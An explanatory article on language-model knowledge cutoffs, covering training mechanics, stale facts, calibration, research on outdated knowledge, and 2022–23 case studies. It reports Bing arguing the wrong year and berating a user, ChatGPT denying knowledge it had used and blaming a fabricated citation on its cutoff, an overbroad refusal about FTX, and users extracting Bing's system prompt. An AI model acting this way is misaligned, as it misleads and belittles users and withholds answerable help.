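# Knowledge cutoffs: early ChatGPT's errors about recent events, and how a model should say what it may not know

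## What is a knowledge cutoff, and why does a chatbot have one?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of text, which has to end at some date. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which the collection contains little or no text. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a cutoff of September 2021, so it was already fourteen months out of date when the public began asking it about the news.

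In the winter of 2022–23, users caught ChatGPT and the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine presenting outdated facts as current, denying knowledge they had and, in one famous exchange, insisting on the wrong year. These errors are easier to understand if you know how a model learns facts and how it can still receive new information after its training ends.

### How facts get in, and why they stop

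The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software then calculates a penalty, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text.

Suppose the text is a 2021 news story that has reached the words "the British prime minister, Boris". The penalty is about 3.9 if the model gives the next word, "Johnson", a probability of 0.02, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. After each batch of text, the software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller.

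A model learns that Boris Johnson is prime minister as a by-product of learning to predict text. Thousands of documents mention his name alongside the office, and the model can only predict those documents well if its weights link the two. That link is spread across many weights that also serve other predictions, so a developer can't look up an entry for "prime minister" and correct it when somebody else takes office.

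The penalty also measures only prediction. Aalto University's *Limitations of Prompting*, a chapter of a course on working with language models, illustrates this with the pattern "The capital of [country] is [city]". A model learns the pattern and fills the slots from statistical regularities, but it cannot reliably distinguish a fact it has learned from a pattern it is extending.

When training ends, the model's weights stop changing. Answering questions doesn't change them, so even a million conversations about a new prime minister won't update the model, though the developer may use those conversations to train a later one. Developers mostly save new text for the next release. In principle they could keep training the released model on each week's news, but the computing costs money, further training can damage the model's existing abilities, and a model with new weights has to be tested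 again.

Testing also accounts for part of the delay between the cutoff and the release. OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after it determined that the model's hacking abilities could reach the level the company classes as "critical".

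### What can still reach the model

Pretraining produces a text predictor, which makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with three more questions. Post-training, a later round of training on example answers and ratings, teaches it to reply. This stage also changes the model's weights. The people who write the example answers work after the pretraining text ends, often months later, and almost inevitably include a few later facts. A model can therefore know some news from after its cutoff without knowing the period in general.

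During post-training, the developer can also teach the model its own name and cutoff. A model can't inspect its weights to find out when its training text ended, so it will guess if nobody has taught it the date. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a survey on a marketing blog, reports that the maintainers of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, call self-reported cutoffs unreliable for this reason. The stated cutoff, which a developer publishes or a model gives when asked, can therefore differ from the effective cutoff, the date up to which tests show that the model knows a given subject.

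A developer can also give the model new information without changing its weights. Before a conversation starts, the developer can add a system prompt, which often contains the date and some instructions on behaviour. The model treats this as the beginning of the text it has to continue. If a chatbot's system prompt in November 2022 had included the sentence "Rishi Sunak became prime minister in October", the model could have used it straight away, much as it would use a sentence from the user. The effect lasts only as long as the text is there, so in a new conversation without that sentence, the model would again treat Boris Johnson as prime minister.

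In a similar example from Aalto University, a model with a January 2025 cutoff can't reliably report the result of a March 2025 election from its training alone. It can answer from a trustworthy news report if it is given one. Rewording the question doesn't help, because that adds no information.

Models now have plenty of room for such additions. OpenAI specifies that GPT-6 Astra can take in up to 922,000 tokens at a time, the length of several long novels. But a person or a program still has to choose what to add.

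Today's date is one of the things that somebody has to put in. A model has no clock. Its output depends on its weights and on the text in front of it, and one can write the whole dependence as

$$p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Time does not appear in the formula. Run the same weights on the same text in December 2022 and again in December 2026, and the probabilities come out the same. The wording of the reply may vary, since most chatbots pick each token with some randomness, but the randomness carries no information about the calendar. Unless the system prompt, the user or a document in the conversation supplies the date, the model can only infer one from what it has read, and what it has read stops at the cutoff.

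### Memory and search

Web search automatically adds text to the conversation. The model writes a query, the software around it runs it and inserts the results, and the model continues from there. This does not change the model's weights, which are all it draws on when it answers from memory.

OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* makes the same distinction. ChatGPT answers from what the model learned in training unless search is on, in which case it can consult current web pages and cite them. To tell the two kinds of reply apart, OpenAI advises users to look for the search icon or links to sources. These signs work less well for telling which parts of a single answer came from the web. OpenAI describes "deep research", its tool for longer investigations, as combining the web with the model's internal knowledge, so some sentences in a well-referenced answer may still come from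 training.

ChatGPT in 2022 had no search, so it answered entirely from memory. OpenAI now has search on by default, but search brings errors of its own, and a paywall or a site's rules for automated visitors can keep the relevant page out of reach. Businesses that build products on a model decide whether to offer search, and an organisation's administrator can disable it, according to *Models overview*, Anthropic's page on its current Claude models. The same model may therefore look things up in one product and answer from memory in another.

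### Four terms for being wrong or unsure

OpenAI and Aalto University both use "hallucination" to mean a false statement that a model makes with confidence. The word is too broad for questions about recent events because it covers two different kinds of mistake.

A stale fact is a statement that was true when the training text was written but has since become false. A chatbot that named Boris Johnson as the current British prime minister in December 2022 would have been giving a stale fact. A confabulation is an invented answer that was never true, such as a citation to a newspaper article that nobody wrote. The difference matters when checking an answer, because many real but old documents would confirm a stale fact, while a search for the invented article would find nothing.

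Calibration is the match between expressed confidence and how often the answers are right. If a model puts its confidence at 80 per cent on each of a hundred answers and is well calibrated, about eighty of them will be correct. Written as a condition, it says that

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c$$

for every level of confidence $c$. Calibration depends on the world as well as on the model. A model could be perfectly calibrated about office-holders in September 2021 and overconfident about them a year later without a single weight having changed, simply because some of them had left office.

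Abstention means declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge. For example, a model abstains if it is asked who won an election held after its cutoff and replies that it does not know. Aalto University points out that abstaining can avoid an unsupported claim. Deciding when to abstain is difficult. An instruction such as "If you're not certain, say so" encourages a model to express doubt, but it can't guarantee that the model will do so for the answers that warrant it.

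### Stated cutoffs and release dates

Developers publish a cutoff for most of their models, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists both a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which fall in the same month for that model. The second label exists because, as Aalto University warns, a cutoff does not guarantee complete or accurate knowledge of everything before that date.

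The table below lists each model's stated cutoff and release date. For the older Claude models, the cutoffs come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and the release dates from Anthropic's *Release notes*. For Claude Fable 5.2, the June 2026 cutoff comes from the overview of current models and the release date from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Gemini cutoffs come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* and the release dates from Google's changelog for developers.

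GPT-6.2 Astra has the weakest sourcing. Rojas (2026) reported the release date in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, but the cutoff comes from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Released | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | September 2021 | 30 November 2022 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, preview (Google) | January 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 10 |
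| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | August 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains | 2 September 2026 | 5, or 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 |
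| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 |

The gaps are approximate. When a developer gives only a month for the cutoff, the gap starts at the end of that month. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October 2026, is not included because it has no confirmed cutoff.

The newest Claude and GPT models came out two to six months after their cutoffs, compared with fourteen months for ChatGPT. A single date doesn't describe Gemini 3.8 Flash well. Google DeepMind gives the model's cutoff as March 2026 but warns that knowledge in some domains may be limited to January 2025, the date for the Gemini 3 family as a whole. One plausible explanation is that the company added newer text on some subjects to an older base.

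A newer model does not always have a later cutoff. Claude Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1 by ten weeks and has the same cutoff. Earlier in the year, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 over eight weeks, all with data up to January 2026.

A model's knowledge also keeps ageing after release, for as long as people use the model. In September 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users but promised to keep them running until further notice. Their cutoff is January 2025, so those users were already working with knowledge more than nineteen months old. Claude Fable 5.1 had the shortest gap between cutoff and release in the table, and Anthropic says it will not retire the model before 1 September 2027. By then its knowledge will be fourteen months old, as old as ChatGPT's was at its release.

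## What did ChatGPT and Bing get wrong about recent events in the winter of 2022–23?

By mid-January 2023 nearly all the text ChatGPT had learned from was more than fifteen months old. In that time Russia had invaded Ukraine, Elizabeth II had died and Elon Musk had bought Twitter. The errors about recent events that users and journalists reported that winter fall into four kinds:

- The chatbot gave a stale fact as current.
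- It denied having knowledge that it had just used.
- It refused to discuss an event at all, on the grounds that the event was recent.
- It got the present date wrong.

The wrong dates come from Bing and the other examples from ChatGPT.

### Old facts given as current

In January 2023 ChatGPT named Jair Bolsonaro as the president of Brazil, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT knows Elon Musk is Twitter's CEO*. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had beaten him in the election the previous autumn and taken office on 1 January. The answer would have been correct when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, because Bolsonaro was still president then.

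Another tester asked who the British monarch was. As Shaun (2023), in *Is ChatGPT lying about training updates?*, recounts, ChatGPT answered that Elizabeth II had been monarch since her coronation in 1953. She had died four months earlier. The reply did include a temporal disclaimer, a remark that ChatGPT had limited knowledge of events after 2021. That gave a careful reader a reason to check, but the wrong name still stood as the answer. (The date is off too. Elizabeth became queen in 1952, and no cutoff explains that mistake.)

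Semafor got a more accurate answer on the same subject. ChatGPT replied that the Queen had died and that Charles had succeeded her, though it still called him Prince Charles. The two tests may have been worded differently. Semafor did not print its question, and one that mentioned the Queen's death would have given away most of the answer. Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* lists sensitivity to phrasing among the chatbot's limits, since small changes could produce very different replies.

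ChatGPT also produced outdated material in creative writing. In the Star Tribune's *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT*, the journalist Kevin Roose reported that he asked for an opening monologue for a late-night show and got topical jokes about Donald Trump pulling out of the Paris climate accord. The United States had rejoined the accord in February 2021, seven months before ChatGPT's cutoff, so the cutoff alone can't explain the outdated jokes.

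### Knowledge that ChatGPT denied having

Around 11 January the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz tweeted that ChatGPT "is getting training updates and lying about them". He had asked it about Twitter's chief executive, and it had named Elon Musk, who took over the company in October 2022.

When Semafor asked the same question, ChatGPT also named Elon Musk, but prefaced its answer with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2021". Musk was the right answer to the question, but he was not Twitter's chief executive in 2021. When Semafor asked for clarification, ChatGPT apologised, called its information incorrect and said its knowledge stopped in 2021. It then named the two people who had run Twitter that year, Jack Dorsey and Parag Agrawal. ChatGPT also backed down and apologised when Kantrowitz challenged the date.

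A user who believed the apology would have been worse informed than one who read only the first reply. Agrawal replaced Dorsey on 29 November 2021, two months after the cutoff, so ChatGPT's corrected answer also drew on newer knowledge while saying it had none.

Kantrowitz claimed that newer material had got into the model and that ChatGPT was lying about it. The first claim is probably right. ChatGPT could conceivably have guessed correctly about Musk, who was a famous chief executive and Twitter user long before he bought the company, but luck is a much weaker explanation for its answers about Agrawal and the Queen's death.

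OpenAI did not respond to Semafor's request for comment. Two months later, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) stated that the vast majority of GPT-4's pretraining data ended in September 2021, and added in a footnote that the pretraining and post-training data contain "a small amount of more recent data". ChatGPT ran on an older model in January 2023, but OpenAI was working on both models in the same period, and post-training could have added later facts to either.

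Shaun similarly suggested at the time that OpenAI was partway through an update and some newer information was coming through. The timing fits, since OpenAI had released a new version of ChatGPT a day or two before the tweet. But Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Update Brings Improved Accuracy* (2023) found little in the release notes beyond a promise of "improved factuality", so nobody outside the company could tell whether the answer about Musk arrived with that update.

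The charge of lying is weaker. To lie about when it learned of Musk's takeover, ChatGPT would have needed a record of when it learned it, and a model's weights contain no such record. More likely, training had separately taught the model a few facts from 2022 and a stock sentence about its 2021 cutoff, and the question about Twitter brought out both. Kantrowitz's milder complaint to Semafor, that the bot "should be more truthful about how it knows what it knows", holds up whether or not the behaviour counts as lying.

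He also wondered whether ChatGPT was learning from its users. This worried him because Tay, a chatbot Microsoft launched in 2016, had picked up Nazi rhetoric from the public within hours. But ChatGPT could have learned about Musk's takeover from users only if OpenAI had trained it further on their conversations.

### Refusing the whole subject

In December 2022 Alan Murray, then Fortune's chief executive, asked ChatGPT whether the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was a "Lehman moment" or a "Madoff moment", in effect a bank failure that endangers the financial system or a fraud that mostly ruins its own investors. ChatGPT replied that it could not provide information on the collapse or make the comparison because it could not browse the internet or "provide information on current events". Murray, writing in Meyer and Murray (2022), *The advent of OpenAI’s ChatGPT may be the most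 important news event*, took this as a sign that the developers were managing to "inject some humility into answers".

He had a point. FTX failed in November 2022, fourteen months after the cutoff, and ChatGPT abstained where it could have invented a story. But it also refused more than it had to. Lehman Brothers and Bernard Madoff's fund both fell in 2008, so the training text would have covered them at length. ChatGPT could have explained how the two cases differ and what facts about FTX would show which one it resembled. Murray's question already included the main news, that the exchange had collapsed.

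The reason ChatGPT gave was also too broad. It ruled out all current events, yet a month later the same product named Twitter's new owner. So the refusal is poor evidence of what the model had learned about FTX.

Some refusals that winter may have been due to chance. In *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis report that a question about the gender of the first US president got correct answers, incorrect answers and evasions on different occasions. They also report that OpenAI responded to examples of racist and sexist output with a largely canned refusal, which then blocked some harmless requests. They were not writing about news, but a canned refusal for current events would produce just what Murray saw.

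In other cases ChatGPT was right to refuse. When Search Engine Journal asked what had changed in ChatGPT's January 2023 update, ChatGPT replied that it could not give specifics because its knowledge ended in 2021, and text from 2021 could hardly have described those changes.

### Bing and the wrong year

Axios called outdated knowledge "probably one of the easier problems to fix", and in February 2023 Microsoft seemed to have fixed it with its new Bing chatbot, which could search the web. On 12 February a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked the chatbot where Avatar was showing that day. The user wanted a cinema in Blackpool, in the north of England (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*).

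The programmer Willison (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed, in *Bing*. Bing first responded as if the question were about the 2009 film. When the user specified the sequel, *Avatar: The Way of Water*, Bing answered that it was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022. The film had already been in cinemas for eight weeks. Disney had set that opening date in 2020, so a model trained on text from 2021 would have learned of the film only as a forthcoming release. Up to this point, Bing had only given outdated information.

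The user then asked for the date, and Bing correctly gave 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out that the film must therefore already be out, Bing disagreed. Business Today (2023) and Pringle both quote its reply, which said the film had not yet opened and added, "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022."

The user asked how 2022 could be in the future if the year was 2023. Bing conceded that it could not, but replied that it had meant to give the date as 12 February 2022 and that the film was about ten months away. Ten months is correct, counting from February 2022. Bing had removed the contradiction by replacing the correct date and keeping the false claim that the film had not yet been released.

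After that, Bing kept insisting that the year was 2022. When the user said a phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. It cited the web, the news and the calendar as its sources and told the user, "You have not been a good user". It threatened to end the conversation unless the user admitted the mistake, dropped the subject or started again "with a better attitude". Bing provided buttons for the first two options.

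Missing information does not explain much of this. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) noted that Bing gave the right date when asked for it directly. Bing had probably been warned about the limits of its knowledge too. Users had tricked it into revealing its system prompt. According to the copy that Willison reproduced, the chatbot's internal knowledge was current only until some point in 2021, and it was instructed to run a web search whenever a user wanted information. Willison thought the chatbot might have invented the text, but noted that several people had extracted nearly the same document by different methods. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine.

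The Decoder took the Avatar error as a sign that Bing ran on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. But Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* describes a newer OpenAI model that the company considered much more powerful.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, acknowledged that Bing had trouble with questions that need very timely data, such as live sports scores. It also warned that sessions of fifteen or more questions could confuse the model or lead it to answer in an unintended tone. Microsoft soon limited users to five messages per session. That limit would have cut short Bing's scolding in the Avatar conversation but would not have prevented the error, because Bing was wrong about the film by the user's second message and had switched to saying the year was 2022 by about the fifth.

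### Errors that have nothing to do with the cutoff

People were also collecting all kinds of ChatGPT failures that winter, and their lists mix errors about recent events with ordinary mistakes. Borji's *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023) sorts examples, mainly from Twitter, into eleven categories, none for outdated facts. Marcus and Davis set up a public database where anyone could add an error. They call its categories, which include a catch-all "other", rough and arbitrary.

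A stale fact is an answer that would have been right on the day the training text ended. "Bolsonaro" is one, but many of the listed failures would have been wrong even then. Search Engine Journal tried some prompts from one such list on the January update. One asked how many times Argentina had won the football World Cup. The correct answer in 2021 was two, for 1978 and 1986. ChatGPT had got this wrong before the update, and afterwards it gave a different wrong answer. It also failed to say which of two retired basketball players, Shaquille O'Neal and Yao Ming, was taller, although the answer had been known for decades.

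The World Cup question is hard to mark because Argentina had won a third title in December 2022. Search Engine Journal ignored that title and accepted "two" as correct. That is fair as a test of what the model learned from its training text, but "two" would have been an outdated answer for a user who wanted the current total.

ChatGPT sometimes wrongly attributed its confabulations to its knowledge cutoff. The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog about academic publishing, found that it had cited a study that did not exist and asked it why. ChatGPT answered that it lacked the most recent research because its knowledge stopped in 2021. But the citation was a confabulation, which the cutoff could not explain. "Lacking currency is not the same as lying," the blogger objected. Users who knew that ChatGPT was out of date could easily have accepted its explanation, and might then have looked for a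 newer version of a paper that never existed.

### How good is the evidence?

The wrong year is the best supported of these cases. Willison first thought the screenshots looked like a prank, but decided they were probably real because they matched other strange conversations with Bing and because the Reddit user's history looked ordinary. Stronger evidence came from the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who got the same behaviour by asking about another film, *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever*, which had come out in November 2022. The Verge's *Microsoft’s Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) reports his test and cautions that nobody could authenticate every such conversation, though screen recordings and its own reporters' chats suggested that many were real. When Pringle showed Microsoft the replies, a spokesperson did not dispute them and said that the system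 might make mistakes during the preview.

Press coverage of the Bing case adds less evidence than it seems to. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 511* lists four reports, but the first is a tweet sharing the Reddit user's screenshots. The entry's summary also refers to films "released in 2023", which is the wrong year for Avatar.

Most of the ChatGPT cases come from one person asking once. This is true of its answer about Bolsonaro, its claim that the Queen was alive and its refusal to answer about FTX, and a second attempt might have gone differently. Its answer about Musk is better supported because Kantrowitz and Semafor both got it.

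Nobody can repeat the tests on the same product. OpenAI updated ChatGPT twice in its first six weeks and explained little of what it had changed, while Microsoft was releasing changes to Bing daily. Borji's archive went through eight versions in two months, and OpenAI had already fixed some of the failures in it. Contributors to Marcus and Davis's database had to name the model and supply the text or a screenshot, but did not have to give the date of the conversation, which readers would need to work out which version made the mistake.

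The collections can't show how common these errors were, because people sent in failures and not correct answers. Marcus and Davis left successes out on purpose. Axios quotes one expert's estimate that ChatGPT made things up 15 to 20 per cent of the time, but that covers every subject and doesn't isolate outdated facts. Measuring those errors would have required asking one fixed version the same set of dated questions many times, which none of these testers did. Isolated tests are still hard to interpret. The Columbia Journalism Review describes how, in January 2026, ChatGPT correctly answered a question about the US attack on Caracas that it had got wrong for another publication days before.

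## Why does a model give an old fact as if it were current?

When ChatGPT named Jair Bolsonaro as Brazil's president in January 2023, it gave the answer that nearly all its training text supported, since that text ended while he was in office. A missing update is the simplest cause of a stale fact, but models also give outdated answers about changes that happened years before their cutoffs. Those errors are related to how pretraining mixes text from different years. Post-training also pushes the model to answer when it could say that it doesn't know.

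### One question, many years of answers

People write in the present tense about whatever is true at the time. Journalists called Janet Yellen the chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2016 and Jerome Powell the chair in 2019, and a training collection may well include articles from both years. Pretraining usually ignores the dates of documents, so the model has to learn two endings to almost the same sentence.

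It does best by matching the mix. Suppose a share $q$ of the articles name Yellen and the rest name Powell. If the model gives "Yellen" a probability of $p$ and "Powell" the remainder, its average penalty is

$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. If 70 per cent of the articles name Yellen, a well-trained model gives her a probability of 0.7. A chatbot that always picked the likeliest name would then answer "Yellen" every time, even though 30 per cent of the articles name her successor. Real articles contain other clues to their date, and a model can use similar clues in a question. But a bare "Who chairs the Federal Reserve?" has none.

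Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) called this effect "averaging" in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* and tested for it. They further trained two versions of T5, an older Google language model, on news from 2010 to 2018. One version was trained on the text without dates, and the other on the same text with a label such as "year: 2014" in front. They then tested both on fill-in-the-blank statements about facts that change, such as which team a footballer plays for. The full set has 50,310 statements, each for a particular year between 2010 and 2020.

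They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. On questions about 2010–18, the version with year labels scored 29.6 and the one without them scored 28.1. On questions about 2019–20, years from which neither version had seen any news, the scores were 22.2 with labels and 19.8 without.

Those gains are modest, but the individual mistakes show that averaging can make an answer too new as well as too old. Asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the version without labels answered Yellen, though Powell had taken over in February 2018. Asked who headed the British government in 2011, it answered Theresa May, who took office five years later. The model tends to choose whichever name was most common or newsworthy over the whole period.

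Neither version predicted any change that came after its training text. The year labels only helped the model keep using facts that had stayed the same.

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, found a similar problem in a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They then compared the model's answers with the correct ones for each year. The best match was 2019, three years before the cutoff.

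Llama 2 had an F1 score of only 17.2 when the researchers compared its answers with the correct ones for 2022. The score rose to 55.9 when they compared each answer with whichever year's correct answer fitted best. Some of that rise is luck, because a question with fifteen past answers is easier to match by accident, but the gap suggests that many of the wrong answers had once been right.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the model a little further on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning the year. Its score for 2022 rose to 27.9. Stating the year in the prompt, along with a few worked examples, raised it almost as much. The extra training is very unlikely to have supplied the missing facts, since the test questions came from different Wikipedia pages. So Llama 2 had already learned many of the newer facts in pretraining and was answering with older ones. Training on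 answers from random years did not shift its answers towards the present, so the model probably hadn't just learned the test's format.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that Llama 2's answers tend to date from 2019 because training collections contain too little text about the most recent facts. They didn't measure this, and they note that outsiders don't know exactly what Llama 2 was trained on. Dhingra and colleagues observe that web collections hold more documents from recent years than from earlier ones, which seems to conflict with this explanation, but they can both be true. People write more each year, but text about a particular fact also accumulates for as long as the fact holds. In September 2022, someone who had run a company since 2019 would have had three years of articles naming them as its head, while someone appointed that August would have had a few weeks' worth.

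*TiMoE* (2025), a later design that takes dates into account, switches off the parts of the model that belong to periods after the date of the question. It scored about 3 per cent better than ordinary models of similar size and gave fewer outdated answers.

### Does the model register that an answer is old?

If models were less confident about outdated facts, developers could use confidence to catch them. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works on six open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

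The test has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts: who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. The researchers compared each model's answers with dated lists of office-holders and owners from Wikidata, a public database, as it stood in April 2026. They sorted the answers by whether the post had changed hands since the model's cutoff and by whom the model named. These examples come from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

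| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | Question | Llama 2's answer | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable and correct | No | Chair of the Bank of England in 2014 | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Owner of Dynabook in 2020 | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 | Wolf | Shapiro |
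| Confabulation | Yes | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 | Bilić | Jelavić |

"Stale recall" here means that the model names someone who had left a post before its cutoff, and the post has since changed hands again. Thomas Tuchel left Paris in 2020, so Llama 2's training data could have included his successor. Tom Wolf was still governor at the cutoff, so the answer naming him is instead the same kind of error as ChatGPT's about Bolsonaro.

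Elbadry and colleagues then examined the models' hidden states, the numbers passed between layers as a model computes its next word. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to distinguish stale recall from confabulation. On facts it had not seen in training, the probe had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so random guessing would score 0.5.

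The models' internal activity therefore differs between an old answer and an invented one. But an answer counts as confabulation if it matches nobody on the Wikidata list, so a real coach missing from the list would be counted as invented. The comparison also left out the obsolete-current answers, so it doesn't show that a probe could tell "Wolf" from an invention.

A second probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93 at predicting whether the correct answer had changed since the model's cutoff. The researchers used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have relied on the year in the question. Eleven other methods, most of them based on the model's confidence or the consistency of its answers, averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. A threshold meant to flag the most uncertain fifth of answers missed 55 per cent of the stale recall. In 31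 per cent of the stale recall, the model was more certain than in its median correct answer.

"Certain" here refers to the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Elbadry and colleagues did not ask the models to say how sure they were, so the results don't settle how well a chatbot could express such doubts in words.

It may seem odd that a model could carry any sign of an event that its training text never mentioned. It can't have a record of the event. The researchers took their labels from the 2026 data, and the probe learned which internal patterns tended to go with a later change. One such pattern could simply be how often a post changes hands. They tested this with a formula that ignores the model altogether and estimates the chance of a change as

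$$1 - e^{-\rho \Delta},$$

where $\rho$ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff and $\Delta$ is the number of years since. Where there were earlier changes to count, the formula scored 0.71, better than any of the confidence methods. The probe scored 0.91 on the same questions, so it was picking up something more. It also did better on facts with many dated mentions in a large public collection of training text (0.95) than on those with few (0.78). Perhaps the hidden states reflect how settled an answer looked in the text that the model learned from.

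The signal also varied between models. The researchers asked two models the same questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score at least 97.5 per cent of the time. However, each model had its own probe, trained on its own labels, so some of the difference could come from the probes.

Little of this information seems to reach the answer. When Elbadry and colleagues traced how much each layer contributed to the chosen word, the pattern for stale recall was nearly the same as for confabulation, with an average correlation of 0.94. A developer could still use the signal. In a simulation where only a fifth of the answers could be checked, the probe found 63 per cent of the outdated ones, compared with 49 per cent for the formula and 45 per cent for a measure of uncertainty. But the probe requires access to the hidden states,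 and nobody has yet shown that it works on models as large as the leading chatbots.

### What post-training changes

Post-training determines whether a chatbot replies with a name, a warning or "I don't know". In the post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) gave three reasons why the chatbot's plausible but incorrect answers were hard to fix.

One reason OpenAI gave for ChatGPT's false answers was that its reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". Human trainers ranked replies, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. ChatGPT then learned to write replies that the second model would score highly. Nothing in this process checked replies against the world, so a trainer who didn't notice that a fact was out of date could rank the reply highly. OpenAI also observed that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, which probably made ChatGPT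 less likely to say "I don't know".

Another reason was that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. It may have declined Murray's question about FTX because of this caution.

OpenAI's remaining reason is that the best reply in an example conversation depends on what the model knows, but the trainers who wrote the examples could only write what they knew themselves. If a trainer in November 2022 wrote that Elon Musk runs Twitter, and nothing in the model's pretraining text supported this, the example would teach the model that fact but also a general habit of naming people without grounds. A trainer who wrote "I don't know" about something the model had learned would teach it to deny its own knowledge. ChatGPT made both kinds of error that winter, and OpenAI warned that it could claim not to know an answer and then get it right when the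 question was slightly reworded.

Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when they trained Llama 2 on 2022 answers. They let the model attempt each question ten times and kept the questions on which its attempts came closest to the correct answer. A smaller Llama 2 scored 20.5 when trained on this selection and 19.5 when trained on a random selection of the same size. The difference is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, but it is small.

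Post-training can also damage calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after this stage on multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from roughly 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why the pretrained model was so well calibrated. If a model were systematically overconfident, scaling down its high probabilities would reduce the pretraining penalty, so training tends to remove the overconfidence. Reinforcement learning optimizes a different objective and doesn't have this tendency.

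The GPT-4 result is from 2023 and concerns exam questions with four options, so it doesn't measure confidence about recent events. Good calibration in pretraining wouldn't prevent stale facts, because the model is calibrated to its training text.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and his co-authors, three of the four at OpenAI, also suggest why models still guess after years of work on the problem. Developers compare models on standard sets of questions called benchmarks, most of which give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

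Suppose a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Answering earns $p$ points on average, and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores better on average whenever $p$ is above 0. A developer who uses test scores to choose between two models with the same knowledge will therefore choose one that always guesses over one that sometimes abstains.

A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, answering earns on average

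$$p - L(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The size of the penalty therefore sets the confidence that a model needs before it should answer:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answer only if more likely to be right than |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but this is a slip.)

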